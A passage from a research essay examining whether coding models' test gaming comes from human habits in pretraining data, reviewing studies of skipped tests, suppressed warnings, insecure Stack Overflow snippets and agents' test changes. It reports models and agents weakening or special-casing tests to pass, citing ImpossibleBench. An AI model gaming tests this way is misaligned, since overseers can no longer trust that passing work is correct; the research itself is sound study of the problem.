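List<String> names = (List<String>) loadNames();
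```

The compiler can't confirm that the loaded list contains only text, and the marker stops it from reporting this. In Python, a comment does the same for the linter Pylint:

```python
def total(price, quantity, discount):  # pylint: disable=unused-argument
    return price * quantity
```

Pylint would otherwise warn that the function never uses `discount`. The developer may have needed the extra argument to match another function, or may have forgotten to apply the discount. The last example is in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking:

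```typescript
// @ts-ignore
const cost: number = total("3", 4);
```

TypeScript would normally reject this line because `"3"` is text, but the comment lets the program compile. If `total` still adds instead of multiplying, the cost comes out as the text "34".

Python's type checkers accept a similar comment, `# type: ignore`. TypeScript's `any` type and Python's `Any` type also turn off checking for a value. *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type* (2025) describes eight ways developers use `Any`. One researcher read more than 5,000 type annotations in ten large Python projects, and the other sampled 30 more projects. Some of the uses were clearly bad habits. In less clear cases, a precise type existed but the developer used `Any` anyway.

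### How many suppressions answer a false alarm

In *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched 46 popular Python projects that use Pylint and found 7,357 suppressions in 6.7 million lines of code. That is 1.1 per 1,000 lines, close to the rate of skip markers in the Java test code. Fourteen projects had none, and one had 3,200. More than a third of the suppressions concerned naming and other conventions, and about 10% hid warnings about possible bugs.

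For ten of the projects, the researchers used a Pylint option that lists the warnings each suppression hides. Of 1,873 suppressions, 952 (50.8%) hid no warnings. A developer might rename a badly named class, for example, and forget to remove the comment that had silenced the warning. The share of useless suppressions ranged from 3 of 104 in one project to 136 of 138 in another. Some of them referred to a check by a name that Pylint had since changed.

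Leftover and overly broad suppressions can hide new problems. In one file, a comment that originally hid three warnings later hid 56 more, all at least 264 lines away. Nobody seems to have decided to ignore those 56 warnings, so they are weak evidence of evasion.

As with a skip marker in a file, a model that reads a useless suppression can learn that such comments belong in code, but not what prompts them. Commits are only somewhat more informative. In 17 of the 23 commits that Hu and colleagues examined, developers added suppressions together with new code. The suppressions had usually started as a separate commit, but the developers later merged it with the rest. After the merge, nothing shows that the warning came after the code.

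To find the reasons, the researchers read commits, wrote to developers, and analyzed reports by students on Java and JavaScript course projects. False alarms accounted for 34.4% of all cases. But more than half of the cases came from students, who had to justify every warning they left in place. The open-source Python projects alone look like this:

| Reason for suppressing the warning | Warnings |
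|---|---|
| The project follows its own conventions | 73 (35%) |
| False alarm | 63 (31%) |
| Too much work for too little benefit | 26 (13%) |
| Unknown | 22 (11%) |
| Misleading message | 12 (6%) |
| Problem in someone else's code | 9 (4%) |
| Unfinished code | 1 (under 1%) |

The 26 warnings that weren't worth fixing come closest to evasion, but even these seem mostly harmless. The researchers' example is 21 functions that lacked a description because the developers thought they didn't need one.

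*Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) classified 708 suppressions of warnings from two related bug-finding tools in Java projects. It attributed only 4% to 5% to false alarms. In 27% of the suppressions in configuration files and 34% of those in the code itself, the warning was right and the developer had ignored it.

The false-alarm rates differ largely because the studies define false alarms differently. Liargkovas and colleagues had a separate category for warnings that matched a real pattern but relied on an assumption that was untrue of that code. Adding these cases brings the total to between 38% and 45%, not far from the Python figure. The ignored warnings are harder to dismiss, because they suggest that roughly three in ten suppressions in these Java projects hid something worth fixing, although the researchers judged this from the code without asking the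 developers.

### Stack Overflow answers that turn off a check

Programmers also ask each other how to get rid of errors, often on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and some of the answers disable a check. The best-documented case concerns encrypted connections. When an app opens one, the server sends a certificate. The app should check that a trusted authority issued the certificate and that it names the right server, and refuse to connect otherwise. This is a nuisance during development, when a test server may not have a proper certificate. The following Java method makes the check of the server's name always succeed:

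```java
public boolean verify(String hostname, SSLSession session) {
    return true;
}
```

The error disappears and the app works. But *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs* (2023) explains that an attacker with a valid certificate for a different name can now intercept the connection.

Such advice was common. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017) rates 277 (64%) of 431 code snippets about encrypted connections as insecure. In 42 snippets, the method above returned true whatever the server's name. *Secure Coding Practices in Java* (2017) reports that 9 of 11 posts on the topic discussed code that bypasses security checks. Eleven posts is a small sample, and someone who discusses a bypass may be warning against it.

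The same code turned up in finished apps. In *Danger is My Middle Name* (2015), 48 of the 93 Android apps with code for encrypted connections accepted any server name, and 46 accepted any certificate. Some of the class names known for this make the shortcut as obvious as a debt comment would, such as `NaïveTrustManager` and `TrustEveryoneTrustManager`. *An Application Package Configuration Approach to Mitigating Android SSL Vulnerabilities* (2014) describes code in open-source apps that looked "remarkably similar" to code on Stack Overflow, with minor variations in the other apps. Copying from the site seems the most likely explanation, though the apps and the site could have a common source.

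Like a pull request that disables a failing test, a Stack Overflow post can show a model both an error and the change that removes it. But a certificate check is not a test, so a model would have to generalize from turning off that check to turning off any check that fails.

The `verify` method is also relevant to the always-equal objects that models returned in *ImpossibleBench*. Developers may not write such objects, but many have written a method that accepts any input, so a model could have learned the idea from human code instead of discovering it by trial and error.

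### Learning the shortcut or the admission

During pretraining, a model learns to predict both a "temporary hack" comment and the code that follows it, so the comment doesn't make the model any less likely to learn the hack. A FIXME that has stayed in hundreds of repositories for twenty years is also an example of a promised fix that nobody made.

Reinforcement learning might then leave the model with the developers' shortcuts but not the comments admitting to them. Comments don't affect whether tests pass, so a shortcut earns the same reward with or without one. If a second model also grades the code for quality, a comment like "this is a hack" could lower the reward.

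On the other hand, a model has to learn something about what hacks look like to predict the word "hack" in the right places. A model that closely imitated the ArgoUML developer would weaken the test but also leave a comment explaining how to bring the failure back, so a reviewer could easily deal with it. Developers who train models could also use such comments as labels for the code beside them. In *A First Look*, commercial GPT and Gemini models caught most of these admissions, though they also flagged many ordinary comments. But a hack without a comment is much harder to recognize than a comment that says "hack".

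Developers also label only some of their shortcuts. In a survey by Cassee and Di Penta, half of the respondents thought it better to discuss technical debt in an issue tracker than in the code. If a model were trained only on the code, its training data would include those shortcuts without the developers' admissions. It would also lack admissions from developers who wanted to hide a failure, and their shortcuts most resemble test gaming.

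Agents can handle warnings responsibly when instructed to. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) had a language model investigate each of 1,000 warnings in Java projects before acting on it. The agent judged 30.4% to be false alarms, which it was supposed to suppress, and tried to fix the code for the rest. The researchers checked 291 of these judgments and agreed with 91.8%. Without the investigation, the system would have much less protection against hiding real faults. Its final check confirms that the program builds, the warning is gone and the tests pass, and suppressing a warning about a real fault could often meet all three conditions.

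*Mid-Harness* (2026) describes a case in which a test suite was failing with a TypeScript error and the agent was not allowed to edit the test files. Both of the agent's candidate actions tried to silence the error in the test configuration. A verifier scored one 9 and the other 3, because the second used an invalid setting and the tests would still have failed. Silencing the error may well have been reasonable, since it arose from the way TypeScript interpreted an import path. But the verifier based its scores on which setting would work, and neither candidate addressed the cause.

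Comments could also help researchers trace where test gaming comes from. If models learned it from developers who admit their shortcuts, some gamed tests should come with a TODO or a stated reason, at least early in reinforcement learning, before reward has had much effect. A lack of such comments from the start would fit trial and error better, although a model could also have learned from developers who left their shortcuts unexplained.

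## Counting test-weakening code in pretraining corpora

Repositories of human-written code contain many disabled, empty and over-mocked tests, but a model can learn only from those in its training data. Companies rarely publish that data, so researchers who want to count weakened tests have to start with open corpora.

### What the open corpora contain

The best-known open collection of code is The Stack, from BigCode, a research collaboration run by ServiceNow and Hugging Face. To build it, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (*The Stack*, 2022) downloaded 137 million GitHub repositories between November 2021 and June 2022. The repositories held 51.8 billion files, of which only about a tenth were unique. They kept only code with permissive licenses, which allow almost any reuse, leaving 317 million files in 30 languages. Removing near-duplicates cut the number to 195 million.

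Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, built a much larger successor from the archive of Software Heritage, a non-profit that preserves source code. They also added other kinds of text. The largest of their StarCoder2 models trained on this mixture:

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Source files | 775 | 85% |
| Pull requests | 20 | 2% |
| Issues (bug reports and requests) | 11 | 1% |
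| Stack Overflow | 10 | 1% |
| Notebooks, documentation, mathematics and other text | 97 | 11% |

The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) still calls The Stack v2 the industry standard.

A third corpus, CommitPack, consists of 57.7 million commits dated up to 2016, which Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected in *OctoPack*. Each entry includes the file before the change, the commit message and the file afterward. The corpus excludes commits that changed more than one file. BigCode used part of CommitPack to pretrain StarCoder, the predecessor of StarCoder2.

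### What filters do to tests

Lozhkov and colleagues filtered out generated code, encoded data and files with extremely long lines. None of these rules targets tests, so most test files probably stayed in. *CAT-LM* (2023), which presents a model that writes tests, deliberately included test files. It gathered about 15 million code and test files from 200,000 Python and Java repositories and joined test files to the matching code.

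Filtering probably removes many tests from other corpora. *OpenCoder* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) filters out files in which a large share of the lines contain "assert", because these are likely to be tests. That rule is more likely to remove a file of thorough tests than one whose tests have lost their assertions, so the remaining tests could be weaker on average. Another of its rules is based on how often a Python file uses `pass`, a statement that does nothing, and might catch files full of empty tests.

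*Seed-Coder* (2025) scores each file's quality with a model and marks down files with large blocks of commented-out code, which would include commented-out tests. *Dolma* (2024) drops repositories with few or no stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. This shifts the corpus toward established projects, which probably have more tests and so more skipped ones.

Suppose two repositories contain the same long test file, except that one developer has skipped a test. Lozhkov and colleagues' method for removing near-duplicates would probably match the two files and keep only the one from the more popular repository. The corpus would then contain either the running test or the skipped one, but not both.

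### A skipped test and the decision to skip it

The Stack v2's source files are a snapshot, taken from the latest version of each repository's main branch. If a developer had skipped the test of the broken `total` function, a model would see only the skipped test. A corpus of commits also shows what the developer did, here with the added line marked by a plus sign:

```diff
Disable failing test to unblock release

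+@pytest.mark.skip(reason="failing, look at later")
 def test_total():
     assert total(3, 4) == 12
```

A change like this can show skipping as a *response* to failure, which the inheritance claim requires, while a snapshot usually can't.

A model could still, in principle, work out from a snapshot that the skipped test would fail. Lozhkov and colleagues grouped each repository's files together, so the broken `total` might appear near its skipped test. But they put the files in random order and started training with a context of only about 4,000 tokens, so the model would often have seen the two files separately.

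Snapshots also over-represent long-lasting skips, because a test that is disabled for three years is more likely to be off when someone copies the repository than one disabled for a week. Developers had re-enabled 30% of the disabled tests in the Java histories by the end of the study, and a snapshot taken then would not show those skips. Training data built from snapshots therefore contains many abandoned skips and few that developers reversed.

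Pull requests give the fullest record, because they can include the description, the changes, the reviewers' comments and the developer's revisions. But Lozhkov and colleagues' filters and sampling reduced about 300 million pull requests to 3.3 million, and several of the rules affect weakened tests:

- They kept only pull requests that someone had approved or merged. If a reviewer rejected a change because it weakened a test, the model never sees the rejection.
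- They removed comments by bots, which could include automatic reports of failing tests.
- They left out files that a pull request added or deleted entirely, so the deletion of a whole test file would probably disappear.
- They kept only about 100 pull requests from any repository with more than 1,000, and large projects are the most likely to have tests.

Filters on commit messages can also keep vague excuses for disabling a test while discarding documented reasons. Muennighoff and colleagues made CommitPackFT, a small, cleaner version of CommitPack, for teaching models to follow instructions. They kept only commits whose messages had at least five words and began with a verb from a fixed list, which includes "disable" but not "skip" or "ignore". They also removed messages that refer to numbered issues, so "Disable failing test to unblock release" would pass but "Disable failing test until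 bug #99 is fixed" would not.

### How to count weakened tests

A brief search found no published count of skip markers, empty tests or test-weakening commits in any of these corpora. Researchers have studied other defects; for example, *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) examines The Stack v2 for hidden vulnerabilities and licensing risks. Existing methods could also be used to count weakened tests.

The first step is to find the tests. *A Large-Scale Study on the Usage of Testing Patterns* (Gonzalez, Santos and colleagues, 2017) counted a file as a test if it imported a known testing framework and contained typical testing keywords, such as `def test_` in Python. Its results matched a manual check of 20 projects.

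The next step is to search those files for markers such as `@Ignore` or `pytest.mark.skip`. A text search takes little enough compute to run on a whole corpus, but it also finds markers in comments, tutorials and the source code of testing tools. A detector that parses the code, like the one Wang and colleagues built, makes fewer of these mistakes because it can check that a marker is attached to a test, and it can also find empty tests.

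Commented-out tests must be searched for separately, because a parser does not treat comments as code. Kim and colleagues searched Java comments for `@Test` and then checked whether a valid method followed. All 168 commented-out tests they found this way were real. Their tool made mistakes when it compared versions. For instance, when a project moved from the TestNG framework to JUnit 4, developers removed the `@Test` marker from whole classes and added it to each method, and the tool recorded the classes as disabled.

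Deciding which skips are evasive is much harder. People can't read hundreds of thousands of them, but a language model could classify a sample while people check some of its answers. Muennighoff and colleagues similarly had GPT-4 sort about 56,000 Python commits into types such as bug fixes and testing. A classifier of skips would need the commit message and any linked discussion as well as the code. Otherwise it might mistake for evasion the skips that Sarma and colleagues describe, where OpenWorm's developers skipped tests until someone had collected the data.

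Even an accurate classifier would overcount evasive skips if they were rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 skips are evasive, and the classifier flags 90% of those and 5% of the legitimate ones. It would flag 180 of the 200 evasive skips and 490 of the 9,800 legitimate ones. The total of 670 is more than three times the true number.

A standard formula corrects for this. Let *q* be the share of skips that the classifier flags, *s* the share of evasive skips it catches, and *f* the share of legitimate skips it wrongly flags. If *p* is the true evasive share, then *q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), which rearranges to:

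*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Here that gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 2%, which is correct. But if the researchers had measured *f* as 6% instead of 5%, they would have got 0.8%. To measure *f* to within one percentage point, they would have to check about 1,800 legitimate skips by hand.

### A rough estimate for source files

Until someone does this work, we can only estimate the number of evasive skips in a corpus roughly, by multiplying four factors. The table does this for the StarCoder2 training files in Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript and C#, languages whose testing tools all have skip markers.

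| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files in the five languages | 257 million | 257 million | 257 million |
| Share that are tests | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of test files with a skip | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| Share of those with an evasive skip | 2% | 5% | 50% |
| **Files with an evasive skip** | **about 2,600** | **about 39,000** | **about 1.8 million** |

Only the number of files is a direct count. The other factors are assumptions based on measurements from elsewhere:

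- *Tests.* Gonzalez and colleagues found tests in only 17% of 82,447 open-source projects, and on average a project had 6 lines of test code for every 100 lines of other code. In Kim and colleagues' large Java systems, tests made up 36% of the code. The Stack v2 covers GitHub broadly, so its share is probably closer to the lower figure, assuming that shares of files and shares of lines are similar.
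- *Skips.* The high value comes from the C# scan by Paul and colleagues, who found skip markers in 7% of test classes. The lower values are guesses, since small projects may have little reason to skip tests.
- *Evasion.* The 2% and 50% come from the reasons for disabling tests in the Java histories. The middle value allows for the snapshot's bias toward long-lasting skips. Developers never re-enabled the seven tests whose failures they had given up on. If all seven also stayed in the code, they would be about 5% of the sampled tests that were still disabled.

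The high total is 700 times the low one, and the evasive share contributes more to that gap than any other factor. In the middle case, about one file in 330 has a skip of some kind and about one in 6,700 has an evasive one. These totals leave out other test-weakening code, such as loosened assertions, excessive mocks and deleted tests.

### A rough estimate for changes

Commits and pull requests are more relevant to the inheritance claim, and they allow a similar calculation. About 0.8% of commits in the Java histories disabled tests. Those systems have roughly six times the average share of test code, so the low end of each range below uses one-sixth of that rate. The calculation also assumes a pull request is as likely to disable a test as a commit is.

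| | StarCoder2 pull requests | CommitPack, same five languages |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 3.3 million | 16.8 million |
| Disable a test | 4,300 to 26,000 | 22,000 to 130,000 |
| Disable it because it fails | 1,700 to 10,000 | 9,000 to 53,000 |
| Disable it evasively | 90 to 13,000 | 470 to 66,000 |

The highest figures for evasion exceed those in the row above because they also count every case with no discoverable reason as evasive.

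Both corpora therefore probably contain thousands of examples of developers disabling a test because it failed, although only a small fraction of these may be evasive. This supports the first link of the inheritance claim and suggests that a model trained on such data has had some chance to learn to do the same, but it doesn't show how likely the model is to do so.

### Why frequency is not influence

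A model's response to a failing test depends less on the total number of skipped tests in its training data than on how often developers in that data handled similar failures by skipping the test instead of fixing the problem.

If a model learned the proportions in its training corpus exactly, training on 10,000 cases in which a developer skipped a failing test and 990,000 in which a developer fixed the code would lead it to skip 1% of failing tests. Training on 1,000 of each would lead it to skip 50%, although the second corpus contains a tenth as many skips.

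Real corpora seem closer to the first. In CommitPackFT, about 20% of the Python commits were bug fixes. In the Java histories, about one commit in 300 disabled a test because it failed. If both rates held in one corpus, it would have about 60 bug fixes for each such skip. The ratio of repairs to skips after a visible test failure is probably lower, because many bug fixes are for bugs that no test caught.

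The average can also hide contexts in which skipping is normal. For example, a skip might be the most likely next step after a comment that calls a test flaky. During reinforcement learning, a model may also reach situations that are rare in human data, such as a tenth failed attempt to fix the same bug, and the overall ratio is a poor guide to what it will do in them.

Commit messages also complicate the count. In the format that BigCode used for StarCoder, the model reads the old code, then the message, then the new code. If the message is "Disable failing test", the model learns to disable a test when asked, which is following an instruction rather than test gaming. A commit with the message "Fix total" that only skips the test would be closer to test gaming. A search for messages about disabling tests would miss it, so researchers would have to compare each message with the code change.

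Muennighoff and colleagues' test of bug fixing in six languages provides some evidence that context matters. StarCoder fixed 13.4% of the bugs when they gave it ordinary instructions but 30.5% when they used the commit format from its pretraining. The training data was the same, and only the prompt differed. A tendency to skip tests might likewise appear mainly when a task resembles the commits in which developers skipped them.

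But training on more commits does not always have a larger effect. The researchers also pretrained a small model entirely on commits, and it fixed only 3.3% of the bugs. In Python it did worse than a similar model trained on ordinary files. They suspected that the model was too small and had to learn too many languages.

An example's influence also depends on when and how often the model sees it. The largest StarCoder2 model went through its data about four and a half times. Lozhkov and colleagues also cut the Java code from 480 to 200 gigabytes to balance the languages, which would remove more than half of the Java skips.

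A small dataset can have a large effect late in training. StarCoder fixed 8.7% of the Python bugs it was tested on before Muennighoff and colleagues taught it to follow instructions. Training on general conversations raised this to 23.1%, and adding 5,000 commits to the training data raised it to 30.4%. A few hundred evasive skips in a dataset like that could affect a model more than tens of thousands spread through a pretraining corpus, though nobody seems to have tested this.

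### Corpora that outsiders cannot count

Huang and colleagues note that the developers of leading coding models keep their training data private. Lozhkov and colleagues complain that some companies release a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) but not its training data. The estimates above therefore cannot be applied to the models in which researchers have found test gaming.

A private corpus could contain many more weakened tests or many fewer. In the 30 languages that Kocetkov and colleagues counted, only about a fifth of files were permissively licensed, so a company that used code under any license could start with about five times as many files. It might also have private code, whose skipped tests nobody outside the company has studied. But strict filtering could remove most of the weakened tests. The preprocessing for *Seed-Coder* cut the raw GitHub data by about 98%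 before the quality filter ran.

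## Tests written by language models compared with tests written by people

Outsiders can't inspect most companies' training data, but they can read the tests that those companies' models write. If models copy human habits, their tests should resemble people's, including their flaws. If later training adds new habits, the tests should differ from people's in ways that help a model earn reward.

### Smells that models and people share

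Early studies asked a model for unit tests and searched its output for test smells. *Detecting Test Smells in Python Test Code Generated by LLM* (Alves, Santos and colleagues, 2024) did this for GitHub Copilot. *Test smells in LLM-Generated Unit Tests* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared Java tests written by four models with hundreds of thousands written by developers. Some of the same smells appeared in both sets, and the researchers were concerned that human tests had leaked from the training data into the models' output.

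The overlap in test smells is weaker evidence of copying than it seems, because a tool that never learned from human code produces the same smells. *Using Large Language Models to Generate JUnit Tests* (2023) reports that the same two smells were the most common in tests written by people, by language models, and by EvoSuite, which generates tests by automated search. One of the two, Magic Number Test, occurs in almost any short test with a number in its assertion.

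Rarer flaws are more informative. On one of the study's two sets of code, the language models wrote some empty tests and some assertions that would always pass or always fail, while EvoSuite wrote neither. The models included Codex and StarCoder, which were trained on code without any reward for passing tests. If those two wrote some of the flawed tests, reward didn't cause them to. But nobody had shown the models a failing test, so the results don't show how they would respond to one.

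Tests also differ from model to model. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) reports 512 smells in tests written by several models. Amazon Q Developer's tests had the most kinds of smell, and it was the only model to write tests without assertions. Llama's tests had only three kinds. If the models had simply copied the same public code, their tests would probably be more alike, though their training data may also have differed.

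### Do agents mock more?

Coding agents often sign their commits, so researchers can also study their tests in real projects. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes examined 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. They counted a commit as an agent's if it listed an agent as author or co-author. Agents changed tests in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% of other commits. Among the commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others.

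The researchers identified mocks by searching the code for words such as "mock", "stub", "spy", "fake" and "dummy". In a manual check, 94 of 100 commits identified this way did add a mock. The table covers the 496 repositories where an agent had added at least one mock, and gives the share of them in which each group had used each kind of mock.

| Word in the name | Agents' commits | Other commits |
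|---|---|---|
| mock | 95% | 91% |
| spy | 33% | 51% |
| fake | 32% | 57% |
| dummy | 19% | 40% |

Agents seem to use a narrower range, and in particular fewer fakes, which have some working logic of their own, but this may be because they made fewer commits. The table gives the share of repositories where each kind was used at least once, and in most repositories people made many more commits and so had more chances to use each kind. Where agents were less active, the median repository had 5 test commits by agents and 64 others. The table therefore doesn't show that a given agent commit is less likely to contain a fake.

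The gap between 36% and 26% also shrinks when agents and others are compared within the same repositories. In the 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the median shares were 36% for agents and 28% for others. In 282 repositories with fewer agent commits, they were 27% and 24%, a difference that Hora and Robbes call negligible.

Some of the remaining gap may exist because agents write more new tests. In the Java systems that Spadini and colleagues studied, test classes that used mocks usually had them from the start. A group that mostly writes new tests will therefore add mocks in more of its commits, even if its new tests are no more heavily mocked than another group's.

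Data on Java tests support this explanation. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) compared individual new tests of similar length, written by coding agents and by people in the same repositories. They detected no difference in how often the tests created mocks, and tests that created any had an average of 1.47 in both groups. The estimate is imprecise and excludes mocks shared by a whole test class.

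Developers' instructions also affect how much agents mock. In Home Assistant, a home automation project, developers tell agents to mock external services, and 61 of the agents' 87 test commits added mocks. The browser-use developers tell agents never to mock anything except the language model, and Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits there that added mocks, two of which seemed to break the rule.

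### Why pooled comparisons can mislead

Milanese and colleagues collected 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java repositories, dated January 2025 to April 2026. Of these, 18,375 had traces of agents, and the rest had no detectable agent involvement. In a typical repository, and for changes of the same size, 55.0% of agents' pull requests changed tests, compared with 45.8% of people's. With all the repositories pooled, the figures were 60.1% and 59.4%.

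An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose people do most of the work in a project that tests a lot, and agents do most of the work in one that tests little:

| | People's pull requests that change tests | Agents' pull requests that change tests |
|---|---|---|
| Project with many tests | 720 of 900 (80%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |
| Project with few tests | 20 of 100 (20%) | 270 of 900 (30%) |
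| Both together | 740 of 1,000 (74%) | 355 of 1,000 (36%) |

Agents change tests more often than people within each project, but much less often overall, because the overall rate mostly reflects which projects each group works in. The real data had a milder form of the same problem, since agents were concentrated in projects that test less.

The researchers' statistical model avoids this by giving each repository its own baseline and its own gap between agents and people. It also adjusts for the size of the change. Its results are *odds ratios*, where 1 means no difference between agents and people. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For a 50-line pull request, the model's estimated probability of a test change is 56.4% for agents and 43.8% for people. The odds are about 1.29 and 0.78, and dividing the first by the second gives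 the study's odds ratio of about 1.65.

Some results reversed within repositories. In pull requests that changed both code and tests, tests made up a slightly smaller share of the changed lines for agents than for people in the pooled data (51.7% against 52.7%), but the agents' share was about six percentage points higher within repositories.

Individual repositories also varied a lot around the averages. Agents changed tests more often than people in 272 of the 391 repositories and less often in 114.

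### More new tests, less maintenance

The kind of test change matters more for test gaming than the number of changes. The ranges below cover pull requests whose tests call the changed code, pull requests whose tests accompany unrelated code changes, and pull requests that change only tests.

| What the pull request does | Odds ratio, agents to people | Difference per 100 pull requests |
|---|---|---|
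| Adds a test | 1.50 to 1.58 | about 7 to 10 more |
| Modifies a test | 0.70 to 0.76 | about 5 to 8 fewer |
| Deletes a test | 0.51 to 0.77 | about 1 to 4 fewer |

Agents delete and modify tests less often than people do. If they often dealt with failures in these ways, they would probably do both more often than people, so this is some evidence against widespread gaming of this kind in merged code. It can't rule out a smaller amount, because a skip marker or a loosened assertion would count as a modification, as would many honest updates.

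The gap in deletions was smallest for tests that call code changed in the same pull request, probably because many of these tests are obsolete and anyone would have to remove them. This group could also include deletions meant to hide a new bug.

### Tests that lose their checks

Milanese and colleagues also looked for a direct sign of weakening: tests that could detect wrong behavior before an edit but had no check of their own afterward. They found this in 458 (0.79%) of the tests that agents modified and 1,658 (0.49%) of those that people modified.

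Agents lost checks more often than developers in the pooled data, but the statistical model estimates that they did so much less often in a typical repository. Neither figure is a good summary, because a few projects account for most of the cases. Agents clearly lost checks more often in seven repositories and clearly less often in none. The researchers did not inspect the cases, and some could be harmless, such as moving an assertion into a helper function. They conclude that they cannot tell from the data whether agents weaken tests more than developers do.

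Agents did better on new tests. 6.4% of their tests had no check in the test itself, compared with 10.6% of people's tests. Some of this difference may be because people put more of their checks in helper functions. When modifying a test, agents added an assertion somewhat more often than people did (23.5% against 19.6%) and removed one about as often. But changing an expected value counts as removing one assertion and adding another, so these figures don't distinguish repairs from test gaming.

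The results for test smells are inconclusive. Agents' pull requests seemed to add fewer smells than people's when they only added tests, and more when they modified existing ones. Both results were borderline, and neither appeared when the researchers compared individual tests.

A direct count of skip markers would be more useful, but the only one that seems to exist is probably wrong. *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (2026), an earlier study by the same team, reports that agents' pull requests added an average of 1.607 ignored tests, against 0.153 for people's. The agents' average, minimum, maximum and standard deviation exactly match their figures for the Magic Number Test smell, so someone probably copied the wrong row. The later study used a different detector that checks for 21 smells. Only two differed reliably between the groups, and neither concerns skipping.

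No comparable count seems to exist for suppressed warnings. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) cites the nearest figure, an industry estimate that error-masking code became 47% more common after 2023. That estimate covers all code, and hiding an error while a program runs isn't the same as silencing a warning.

### Models avoid deleting code

Agents may delete fewer tests because they delete less code of any kind. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared developers' fixes with those of five models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in Python projects, looking only at code outside the tests. On tasks that all five models solved, the models left out between 28% and 35% of the developer's deletions. They usually found the right file but removed the exact line only about half the time.

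In 29% of the fixes that passed the tests, the model kept the code the developer had removed and added a condition around it. Applied to the broken `total` function, such a fix might look like this:

```python
def total(price, quantity):
    if quantity > 1:
        return price * quantity
    return price + quantity
```

`test_total` now passes because `total(3, 4)` returns 12, but `total(3, 1)` returns 4 instead of 3. Many real fixes of this kind may be correct, and a fix can differ from the developer's version without being wrong. But these fixes are similar in form to the special cases that models added in *ImpossibleBench*.

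Reward could explain why models leave old code in place. The original tests rarely check that old code is gone, so deleting it earns no reward and might break something. When Ebrahimi and colleagues added such a check to 34 tasks, the success rate of four newer models fell from 63% to 42%.

The format of the pretraining data is another possible cause, since data made up mainly of repository snapshots contains few examples of deletion. In a small experiment, the researchers added 12,800 such examples, 0.7% of the tokens, to a model's later training. This reduced the habit by 13.9 percentage points on a benchmark of edits that only delete code. The model was small, but the result suggests that relatively few examples of what developers do, added late in training, can change a habit that seems built in.

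If agents avoid deletion in general, their low rate of deleting tests is weaker evidence of good testing practice. They might game tests in other ways, such as adding special cases or mocks.

### Agents fix failing tests and miss stale ones

A test can also go stale, meaning it still passes after the code changes but doesn't properly check the new behavior. For example, when the shop starts charging tax, the original `test_total` fails and someone will notice, but the loosened version still passes without checking the tax.

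Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, tested how well agents update tests after code changes. They took 314 commits that changed both code and tests in ten Java projects, and undid only the test changes. Seven combinations of agent and model then had to find and update the affected tests. The average F1 score, which combines the share of affected tests an agent found with the share of its choices that were right, was 60% for failing tests, 53% for places that needed new tests, and 36% for stale tests.

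One commit changed how jsoup, a library for processing web pages, indents its output. Several tests failed immediately. Another test removed all line breaks before comparing results, so it passed regardless of indentation, and the developer rewrote it to check the formatting. Shang and colleagues found that agents typically ran the tests and fixed what failed, although the instructions said that passing tests were not enough on their own.

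This fits a habit learned from reward, since a training script that only checks whether tests pass gives a model no reason to improve a test that already passes. But people neglect passing tests too. Milanese and colleagues cite an older study of 61 Java projects. In half of those projects, fewer than a quarter of the bug-fixing commits also changed tests. The benchmark can't compare agents with people, because it treats the original developer's edits as the right answer, and another developer might have missed the same stale tests.

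Even the agents' better score on failing tests is only partly reassuring. They were told that the code was already correct and were forbidden to change it, so they had to make the tests match the code. They could use the same skill to make a test match a broken function.

### New tests that don't run the new code

Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, examined whether agents' tests run the code the agents wrote. Agents changed tests in 49.6% of the 4,387 pull requests that changed code. The researchers measured coverage with and without the agents' test changes for the merged pull requests that changed both code and tests and that they could run. The test changes increased coverage of the new lines in only 23 of 64 Java pull requests (36%) and 136 of 605 Python ones (22%).

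In some of the Java cases, the existing tests already covered everything. In Python, three-quarters of the pull requests without a gain had added tests, but these did not cover any more of the new lines. A test that replaces the new code with a mock would have this effect, but so would a test of something else, and the coverage figures don't show which occurred.

In the Java pull requests where coverage could have risen but did not, agents deleted 82 tests and added 31. There were at most 41 such pull requests, so although the imbalance looks suspicious, one large cleanup could account for most of the deletions.

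The larger Java study compared agents with people, which Dipongkor and colleagues did not do. Among pull requests that changed both code and tests, the full test suite ran 51.3% of agents' new lines and 48.1% of people's, a difference that was not significant. People may therefore leave as much of their new code untested as agents do, at least in Java.

### What merged code leaves out

Most of the repository comparisons cover only merged code, so they leave out pull requests that reviewers refused, which may include some that deleted a failing test. They could be missing a large share of agents' work. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite a finding that projects rejected 46.4% of agents' fixes in a large collection from GitHub. But review was probably light in many of the Java repositories. The median repository had three stars, and agents' pull requests took a median of 0.6 hours to merge, compared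 with 9.7 hours for people's.

Merged tests may also include corrections by people. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, looked at pull requests whose first version included tests. Either a person or the agent later revised those test files in 4% of cases for OpenAI's Codex and 59% for another agent, Devin, but the researchers could not reliably tell which of them had made the revisions.

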